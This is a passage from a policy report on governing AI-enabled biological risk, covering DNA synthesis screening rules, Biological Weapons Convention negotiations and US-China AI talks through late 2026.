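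The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. The position paper supports beneficial open research, while Bloomfield's team would make open access the default and restrict only a small part of the data. The hard cases are models and datasets that are valuable for medicine because they deal with dangerous viruses. A RAND roadmap from August 2026 recommends protecting some of the tools and datasets behind current medical advances, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

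Caution before release has a good argument behind it in these cases, because a developer can publish a model a year late if the restriction proves unnecessary, but cannot withdraw a dangerous model once it is published. The argument is much weaker for the many low-risk models, where a year's delay would slow research without protecting anyone.

The case for restricting access is weaker during an epidemic, when a delay can cost lives. The position paper proposes an "International Bioscience Response Reserve" to give countries fair access in a public health emergency. This would make restrictions easier for poorer countries to accept, but only if they trusted whoever controlled the reserve to open it in time. Their scientists would also need to practise with the tools before an emergency.

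## Can screening of DNA orders work across borders?

Synthesis screening can work across borders because a supplier can check an order from abroad much as it checks a domestic one. The difficulty is getting every supplier to screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it. No law yet in force in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom or China requires every supplier to screen.

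### Why check orders for DNA?

Screening happens at the step where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, which Chan and colleagues call a critical control point. A supplier can spot a dangerous sequence before making it, whichever AI model helped design it.

Worries about synthetic DNA began well before today's AI models. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequately vetting the buyer. The same year, an advisory board to the US government recommended focusing policy on the point where customers order synthetic DNA.

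Screening cannot cover every route to a dangerous microbe. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too.

### From order to delivery

Suppose a university team orders a gene from a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. The supplier first checks the customer. A basic check covers the team's institutional email address, its link to the university and the delivery address.

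Software then compares the order with databases of known sequences to find "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains that US guidance from 2010 recommended comparing each stretch of 200 base pairs (paired letters of DNA), and the proteins it could encode, with large databases.

The vaccine team's order would probably match one, so a specialist at the supplier would review it. The specialist considers what the gene does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it, and may ask for a licence or contact the university's biosafety officer. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier makes and ships the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and, ideally, tells the authorities, because a refused customer can try another company.

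Screening can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless order, or it can miss a dangerous order, which the supplier then ships. Some false alarms are unavoidable because harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous relatives. Each one takes up a specialist's time and delays a legitimate customer, who may go to a competitor next time. A missed order could contribute to a disaster and ruin the supplier's reputation, but the supplier may never learn of it, whereas it has to deal with false alarms every day.

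If dangerous orders are rare, even accurate software will produce mostly false alarms. In an example with invented figures, a supplier receives 100,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. Its software catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless orders. Specialists have about 1,009 orders to review, and only nine are dangerous. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would save about 900 reviews, but if the supplier did this by making the software less sensitive, the software might miss more dangerous orders.

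A Microsoft-led study in 2025 found a weakness in how screening software handled AI-redesigned proteins. Suppliers then improved the software, but Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated tools still varied in performance in later tests.

They also describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material that should have raised questions. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the main industry consortium. A supplier's statement that it screens orders is therefore weak evidence that its screening works.

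### Rules in the United States

US policy has moved slowly from voluntary guidance, issued in 2010, to requirements. In 2024, the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, with a first stage due in April 2025 and stricter requirements in October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump ordered that the policy be revised or replaced within 90 days. His order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which includes an estimated 25% of US human pathogen research, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

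The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Recipients of federal life-sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (single letters of DNA or RNA) through a screening service that NIST has verified. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. An institution can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers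 breaks the rules.

Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but warned that some key terms are vague and that it will create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. Both spoke to *Science*, whose coverage 王 summarises. A future administration could revise the policy without asking Congress.

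Legislation could cover the privately funded laboratories that the policy leaves out. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January. The bill would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, which would include audits and surprise tests of suppliers. The Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000.

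Foreign suppliers with American customers would have to comply, but American suppliers that sell only abroad would not. NTI wants the final law to cover sales to foreign customers too, which would be a considerable improvement because outbreaks spread easily across borders.

A related House bill, introduced on 31 August, is in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and NTI now aims to get a combined bill passed early in the next Congress.

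### Rules in the EU, the UK and China

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whether or not public money pays for the order. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. It would cover more than the White House policy does, but leaving enforcement to 27 countries could make the checks uneven.

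The British government published guidance in October 2024 on screening customers and the sequences they order. The guidance also covers benchtop DNA synthesis machines. It is voluntary, and unlike the American government, the British government has not made compliance a condition of research funding.

China has no national screening guidance, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Some of its large suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the industry consortium and say they screen orders, but without a national rule, no Chinese regulator enforces that promise.

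| Rule | Who is covered | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US White House policy (November 2026) | Recipients of federal life-sciences money and the suppliers they use | Yes, as a condition of funding, fully from October 2027 | The federal government, mainly through funding |
| US Senate bill (January 2026) | Anyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Only if it becomes law | Commerce Department and Attorney General |
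| EU Biotech Act (proposed December 2025) | Businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Only once adopted | National authorities |
| UK guidance (October 2024) | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA | No | Nobody |
| China | No national screening guidance | No | Nobody, though some companies follow the consortium's protocol |

Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules can spread screening without a treaty. Customers in the United States buy about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers. They think this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

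That would be a large gain for one country's law, but the other half includes the suppliers that someone planning harm would look for. A foreign company could also screen only its American orders. NTI notes that the White House policy doesn't require a supplier with both federally funded and private customers to screen them all.

### The consortium, the ISO standard and IBBIS

Suppliers started to agree on common checks before governments did. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and wrote a shared protocol, which they have since updated. It sets out when a match needs attention, how staff should escalate difficult cases and what records to keep. Members hoped to stop customers from seeking out the company with the weakest checks. But the protocol binds only companies that join, and the test with the fictitious organisation suggests that membership does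 not guarantee good screening.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening DNA orders. It applies to gene fragments, whole genes and genomes, and covers production quality as well as biosecurity. No country has to adopt it, but a government or research funder can require it instead of writing its own rules. Mehta and Hopkins expect suppliers to welcome this, because one recognised certificate could then serve them in several markets.

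IBBIS, which helped organise an event at the Paris summit, tries to make such standards usable. It offers suppliers free screening software called the Common Mechanism. An NTI working group took up the idea in 2019, according to NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop the software, and IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that it does not appear to belong to any one government. IBBIS also maintains the map of suppliers behind the count of 69 and runs a group that works on shared screening standards, but it cannot compel suppliers to use the software or the standards.

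### What would a common standard have to settle?

Suppliers need a definition of dangerous sequences before they can screen for them. Early American guidance covered only sequences unique to regulated pathogens. Later screening focuses on genes that help a pathogen cause harm, and the most advanced systems also look for sequences from other sources that have the same function. A broad definition catches more threats but may send more harmless orders to reviewers.

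Countries can use different screening lists, but they need a common minimum and a quick way to add to it. The Senate bill provides for provisional additions, and NIST is developing tests of what a screening tool can detect. Such tests would stay useful longer than a fixed list as AI produces less familiar designs.

Customer checks are harder to standardise. An institutional email address is weak evidence of legitimacy if the person ordering is buying for someone else, so the American guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern, including the end user. Zakaria and colleagues note that criteria for a legitimate customer are often open to interpretation. A useful standard would specify what evidence is enough at each level of risk and accept several kinds from people outside large universities.

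Suppliers also need a way to share records, because each company sees only its own orders. The Senate bill would create a system to detect related orders at different companies. Suppliers could report potentially dangerous orders to it without exposing private information. Extending this system abroad would be difficult, because mistrust between the United States and China discourages sharing information about suspicious customers. A German or Chinese supplier may also be unwilling to report a customer to the FBI. Suppliers could instead report to their own national authorities, which would agree on which cases to pass on.

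Benchtop machines weaken order screening unless they have checks of their own, because their owners can make DNA without placing an order. The White House policy goes further than the 2024 rules by requiring new machines to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gronvall points out that the policy does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers are encouraged but not required to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. An international standard would also need to cover resale, or owners could sell old machines to buyers in countries with no rules.

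Finally, someone has to audit the suppliers. A country will accept a foreign certificate more readily if it trusts the auditor, and a supplier in Kenya or India should not have to pay for separate American and European inspections. Surprise test orders are a better check than reviewing paperwork, as the result with the fictitious organisation shows.

Publishing detailed audit results could reveal which suppliers are likely to let a dangerous order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity", which means making it hard for anyone to identify those suppliers, among the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Customers need to know who is certified, but the detailed results should probably go only to regulators and the supplier concerned.

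### The June 2026 appeal to Congress

In early June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined an appeal for mandatory screening and record-keeping in the United States. Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation organised the appeal with another think tank, the Institute for Progress.

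GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* warns of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode". The signatories asked Congress to act during the current session and states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws. Three weeks later, Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter's main warning in a letter to the White House.

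Wentzel, one of the organisers, told Fortune that the goal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request was also easy for the AI companies to make, because the duties would fall on another industry and would not restrict their models. But that industry's support makes the appeal more persuasive. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the Senate bill, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. They have a commercial reason to support it, since a law would impose similar costs on competitors that now skip the checks.

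The appeal concerned only American law. If Congress acted on it, the effect abroad would depend on how many foreign suppliers wanted American customers and whether those suppliers also screened orders from their other customers.

### Cost, secrecy and fair access

Cost is the easiest objection to screening for suppliers to measure. A company that does not screen can charge less and deliver sooner. Large companies can also absorb the cost of compliance better than small ones, so regulation might protect the market leaders from competition.

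AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that uniform standards can help prevent this, and points to free screening tools such as the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA. Zakaria and colleagues report that studies for the UK and the EU found that the benefits of screening could exceed its costs. This evidence should be treated with some caution because their team includes staff of IBBIS and SecureDNA, and Zakaria led the EU study. Suppliers that use free software also still have to pay a specialist to review flagged orders. Small suppliers would benefit more from a shared review service, or from the government help with ambiguous results that the Senate bill would provide.

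Order records also pose a risk to privacy and commercial secrecy, because an order can reveal which disease a company is working on or which protein it hopes to patent. Eight years of records would be valuable to a competitor or a thief. The Senate bill would exempt customers' information in reported orders from public records requests and require data security for public submissions to the list of dangerous sequences. These are sensible protections against disclosure, but they would not stop a hacker, and a foreign company may still object to an American agency seeing its plans. Keeping routine orders with the supplier and sharing only those that raise a specific concern would reduce the exposure.

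The bill would also let suppliers offer faster review to established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. This would make ordering easier for most university researchers. But if an international standard copied the faster review, a new company or a small laboratory in a poorer country could wait longer for the same DNA.

The objection that matters most for a global system therefore concerns access for scientists in poorer countries. Researchers IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Zakaria and colleagues found little active opposition to screening, but they warn that if the international standard starts with the most advanced methods, suppliers without specialist staff may not take part.

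They propose letting suppliers begin with basic sequence checks, simple identity checks and good records, and add more demanding methods later. This is a better way to reach the hundreds of suppliers that do not visibly screen than asking them to match Twist Bioscience at once. But if some suppliers never moved beyond the basic checks, people seeking dangerous DNA could still order from them. Suppliers using only basic checks could refer any order that matches a sequence of concern to a shared group of experts, funded by wealthier governments. A scientist in Lagos with a legitimate project would then need a timely answer from the group and a way to appeal a refusal.

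## Can the Biological Weapons Convention take in AI?

The BWC already bans biological weapons made with AI's help, because the ban depends on a weapon's purpose, not how it was made. But its members have no agreed way to check each other's compliance, and no permanent group of scientists advises them on what AI has changed. A working group has spent four years on these problems. When its final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, delegates had provisionally accepted most of a report but not settled the hardest disputes.

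### What the convention bans

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. They also give up equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The treaty therefore allows a vaccine company to keep a dangerous virus but forbids a government to keep the same virus for an attack.

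Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". It makes no legal difference whether a weapons scientist found a virus in nature or had an AI model write its genome, so states don't need to amend the ban each time the technology changes.

How the treaty applies to AI models themselves is less clear. A model is not an agent, a toxin or a delivery system, so a developer who publishes one does not breach Article I, even if the model could help an attacker. The treaty also bans development without mentioning research, and the two have never been easy to tell apart. AI makes this harder, because a government could do much of the design work on a computer and call it research.

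Members must pass national laws to apply the ban to people and companies on their territory. The Washington Times (2025) put the membership at 189 states. Israel is among the few countries that have never joined.

### What the convention lacks

In a video message to the December session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention has no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, likens the convention to "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

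A member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a response. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining, and other members had no right to inspect it.

The convention's Implementation Support Unit has four staff, one of them in a temporary post that ends in 2027. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons has about 500. The convention's members are supposed to report every year on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks, but many reports are missing or incomplete, and nobody verifies them.

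The convention has still been useful. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on its meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. That is plausible, although armies may also have avoided these weapons because they are hard to control.

Governments once came close to adding inspections to the convention. From 1995 they negotiated a legally binding protocol under which members would have declared certain facilities, received visits and accepted investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, which stopped the talks because they required consensus. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat, because weapons work can look much like ordinary biology, and that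 visits could expose defence and commercial secrets.

The objection about detection was serious, and it is stronger now that more of the work can be done on a computer. But even a weak inspection system might have made cheating riskier and more expensive, and members have had none in the 25 years since.

### The Working Group

In 2022 the convention's Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group, open to every member, to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. It covers seven subjects:

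- international cooperation and assistance
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws and other implementation
- help for countries that are attacked, and preparation for an attack
- organisation and finance

The group works by consensus, so a single country can block the report. In December 2024, one country's objections on the last evening undid much of that year's progress. By December 2025, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events. By the end of the August 2026 session, they had accepted 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal talks.

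The percentage makes an agreement look closer than it is. Countries accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would accept the whole report, so they can withdraw their support for every paragraph if the report fails. The remaining text also includes some of the oldest disputes, such as whether verification measures could be legally binding and whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, compared the work to climbing the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem.

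In the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript from 18 August, Russia repeatedly blocked routine paragraphs on scientific advice, including one about replacement experts. It did not object to their content but was withholding approval until other countries accepted another paragraph in the report.

Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States also raised some in August. It alone opposed wording on geographical representation and gender balance among the scientific experts. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, while China said that "acknowledge" was the weakest verb it could accept.

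The chair moved much of the bargaining into small groups, which made progress. The smallest delegations had trouble keeping up because many have only one delegate. Even Australia asked for more time on one text because it had been unable to attend every group.

On verification, delegates could at most agree in December to keep talking. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025 version) proposes a new group to study inspections, compulsory declarations and investigations of alleged violations. The new group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032. Members could call a special conference sooner, but inspectors are unlikely before the 2030s.

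### How scientific advice would work

The proposed science and technology mechanism is the part of the report most relevant to AI. Meyer opened the August session by citing reports that AI had designed viruses not seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' understanding of how to control them. The October 2025 draft's general recommendations on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI, so the mechanism would study AI only if governments chose it as a topic.

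Under that draft, which delegates have since edited, governments would set broad themes at each Review Conference, held every five years. If they chose AI-enabled biology as a theme, they could then assign a narrower question at an annual meeting, such as how much AI agents help people use biological models.

A Review Group, to which every member could nominate one expert, would discuss the question for four days and write a general review. A Reporting Committee of 25 experts would then meet twice for three days to consider that review and write findings and recommendations. If the question needed unusual expertise, a temporary group of up to 15 people could bring in outside specialists. The scientists would only advise governments, which would decide what to do with the advice.

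The committee resembles the scientific board of the chemical weapons organisation, whose 25 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. In August the UN's disarmament research institute held a discussion of such boards, where speakers thought recording dissent in the final report was often more useful than hiding it (UNIDIR, 2026). This matters for AI and biology, where well-informed people disagree about uplift. The October draft required the experts to adopt reports by consensus but also to include minority views. In February some delegations still wanted consensus reports, though CBW Events notes that many of them would accept one that set out all the experts' differing opinions.

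Governments also argued about how often the scientists should report. Russia and Cuba wanted the advice to go to the Review Conference. The British delegate replied that holding five annual reports for a single conference would seriously undermine their value. The next day, negotiators agreed that the Review Group would report to members every year and that the Review Conference would also receive a five-year compilation.

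That was an important improvement, but annual reports are still slow compared with the pace of AI. Suppose a worrying new ability appeared in April 2029, just after that year's Review Group meeting, and did not fit any of the group's existing topics. Governments could assign it in December 2029, the Review Group could discuss it early in 2030, and the committee's findings would arrive in December 2030, 20 months after the ability appeared. The models in the Active Site trial went out of date in less time than that. A temporary group might be quicker, but it would need money, and under the October draft any government could stop it by objecting.

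The mechanism could not keep up with individual models, and AI safety institutes are better placed to test them. The mechanism would be more useful on questions that change slowly, such as which stages of weapons work still require rare skills, or what signs of a secret programme an inspector could look for. Secrecy would also limit it, because a developer is unlikely to send detailed results of a dangerous test to a group with experts from every member state.

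Like the UN's AI panel, the mechanism might have more influence than the *International AI Safety Report* on governments that had no part in the Bletchley process, because those governments would have nominated some of the mechanism's scientists and helped choose its questions.

### Access to technology and controls on exports

Article X gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. The two are usually compatible, but they conflict when one country wants to buy something that another considers too risky to sell.

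Suppose a government orders fermentation tanks for a vaccine factory, and the exporting country refuses a licence because it suspects a weapons programme. The buyer wants an explanation and a way to challenge the refusal, since a mistake could leave people without vaccines. The exporting country wants the final word, partly because a mistaken sale could help a weapons programme and partly because its suspicions may rest on secret intelligence.

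This dispute is decades old, and Guthrie says sanctions and other "unilateral coercive measures" are probably the hardest issue in the negotiations. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested after the August session. India and Norway led the talks on sanctions. In the UN's transcript of the closing meeting (United Nations, 21 August), India describes the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany as being on one side, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other.

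Delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said. But they could not decide whether a new advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation. The verb matters because a compulsory report could become a regular public record of complaints about refused exports.

The advisory group would be part of a cooperation mechanism, the counterpart to the scientific advice mechanism. A steering group of 20 countries would recommend projects such as laboratory training and disease surveillance, and a fund would pay for them. India pointed out that members were originally going to be required to pay into the fund, and that supporters had accepted voluntary contributions as a compromise. The Netherlands wants the EU to be able to donate, but the United States has resisted donations from non-members. Many poorer countries care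 more about this mechanism than about scientific advice, and if the fund stays empty, they will have gained very little from the bargain.

AI could make the dispute worse. "Scientific and technological information" could reasonably include a biological model's weights or the data behind it. If American and European institutions adopt managed access or withhold data on dangerous viruses, scientists elsewhere may see this as another way of denying them technology. Deciding foreign applicants' requests quickly and letting them appeal refusals would help.

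UN Security Council Resolution 1540, the rule against weapons work by non-state actors that ministers cited in Seoul, supports the controls by also requiring every state to maintain border and export controls. A Security Council committee reviews countries' reports and helps to arrange assistance, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or fine a government. States must control mainly the technology that appears in treaties, in multilateral arrangements or on national lists. A country that has not listed any AI tools could therefore claim to comply while leaving them uncontrolled.

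The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the EU that began meeting in 1985. Its members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment that need an export licence, and each government decides which exports to license. Members are also supposed to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused, so that a refused buyer cannot just turn to another member. China and Russia do not belong, and some importing countries regard the group as a rich suppliers' club that undermines Article X.

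The group's lists already include some software for machines that make DNA, so adding certain biological models would have some precedent. But the group exempts software and information in the public domain. Licences could therefore cover a model that a company keeps private, whose users the company can vet anyway, but not open-weight models, which are the hardest to control.

### President Trump's verification proposal

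On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a new international effort to enforce the BWC, built around "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments overseas and said many countries were continuing dangerous research. The announcement surprised many specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than 20 years.

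Trump gave almost no detail about the system he proposed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and finds little substance in what he said. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) is more hopeful and advises members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. The Kremlin's spokesman also praised the idea, according to Devdiscourse's *Russia Backs Global Ban on Biological Weapons*, but this did not commit Russia to anything because the system was undefined.

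Little seems to have come of that opening. Guthrie's daily reports on the August 2026 session describe no American plan for an AI system, though they record the United States raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could improve how they collect, compare and interpret information. A system might compare a country's declarations with its equipment purchases, its scientists' publications and its disease reports, then flag any inconsistencies.

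Much of that information is missing or inaccessible. The annual declarations are patchy, and the Working Group's draft suggests letting countries that struggle with the forms submit them in stages. DNA suppliers hold the order records, which customers expect them to keep confidential. Purchases and publications are easier to find but reveal little about intentions, because much of the equipment and research is dual-use.

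Researchers at King's College London and VERTIC, which specialises in checking compliance with treaties, have studied which information would matter most. They mapped hypothetical routes from obtaining an agent to making a weapon, listed the signs each step might leave, and checked which kinds of monitoring could detect those signs. They found important gaps in what the convention's members currently declare. UNIDIR, which describes this work, also reports on early research in Hamburg that uses AI to detect when the bacteria in an industrial process differ from the expected strain, with the aim of doing so without revealing the company's confidential methods.

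The Hamburg method is promising for a factory that has agreed to monitoring, but it would not find a secret laboratory, and a country would first have to let the equipment in. A system that searched more widely would have few examples to learn from, because secret weapons programmes have rarely been discovered. It would also produce false alarms, as DNA screening does, but each of these could lead to an accusation against a government.

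The requirement that "everyone can trust" the software is therefore the most demanding part of the proposal. Members would have to agree on who runs it and whose data it uses, and they would have to be able to examine how it reached a conclusion. A country under suspicion would still be entitled to ask for evidence that people can check, which would often mean sending investigators. The United States could show it is serious by supporting a right to send investigators, including to its own laboratories.

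### The December session and the 2027 Review Conference

The Working Group's final session runs until 11 December. In his opening message, Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Members then hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

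If the delegates agree, the Review Conference will receive draft decisions to create the two mechanisms and the new group on verification. Governments would still have to adopt these decisions, appoint the experts and approve the budget. The October 2025 draft would raise the support unit's staff from four to seven, still very few for so many new tasks. Meyer has warned that some decisions may need rewriting to take effect in 2027. Otherwise they might only start a process that has to wait for the next Review Conference in 2032.

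If the delegates fail, governments can still bring parts of the text to the Review Conference, but none will have to stand by what it accepted in August. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many countries would then pay for another four years of talks.

Some delegates have started to wonder privately about using a different forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. Governments could use it to organise investigations of alleged attacks, and scientific advice to support them, without settling the argument over access to technology. But importing countries would lose their main bargaining chip, so they might well refuse. The protocol also covers use but not development, the stage where AI is likely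 to help a weapons programme most.

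## Could rival powers agree on limits and check them?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and planned to compare how they test new models. They have announced no shared limit on what an AI model may do in biology. In unofficial meetings, experts from the two countries have agreed on much more, mainly about stopping terrorists and other non-state actors. Governments could adopt some of those ideas while keeping most of their secrets, but a ban on dangerous capabilities would need far more intrusive checks than either country has offered.

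### The summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The White House's summary of that summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and North Korea but not AI, and its closest reference to biological risk is a line about bird flu in the poultry trade. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the Chinese summary did not explicitly mention the rivalry over technology either.

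US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on an incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider trade consultations as candid and constructive. When the summit ended, the White House announced the channel and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's one-page statement gave few details, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The two countries reached no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

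Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Neither Berkowitz nor the Associated Press mentions biology in describing the September statements. The term "SI incidents" is broad enough to include the theft of a model with dangerous biological abilities, but unless officials settle in advance whether it does, they will have to do so while the thief is already using the model.

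On 10 November Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Best practices" could mean only advice on setting up tests, in which case neither country would learn how the other's models scored.

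After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human taking part. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither biology nor the exchange on testing. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

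This understanding adds little for biology. It covers the decision to use force, but AI is more likely to help with the research and design that come years earlier. It also does not apply to terrorists. Both countries have already given up biological weapons under the BWC, which applies whether a person or a machine decides to use them.

The rivalry continued throughout. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

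### What experts from both countries have agreed

Specialists from rival countries can use unofficial talks, known as Track II, to explore ideas that their governments have not accepted. Biology has been easier to discuss in these talks than at the summits. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue, on AI and national security, to discuss the concerns both countries share about AI-enabled hacking and biology.

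One set of talks led to a joint statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). Jaime Yassif signed it for NTI and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, for the Chinese side. In CACDA and NTI's *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, they reported "significant agreement" on the risks facing both countries and made seven requests of the international community:

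- Make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors from misusing biology.
- Assess new biological risks jointly, including those from AI.
- Invest in technical safeguards for AI-enabled biology.
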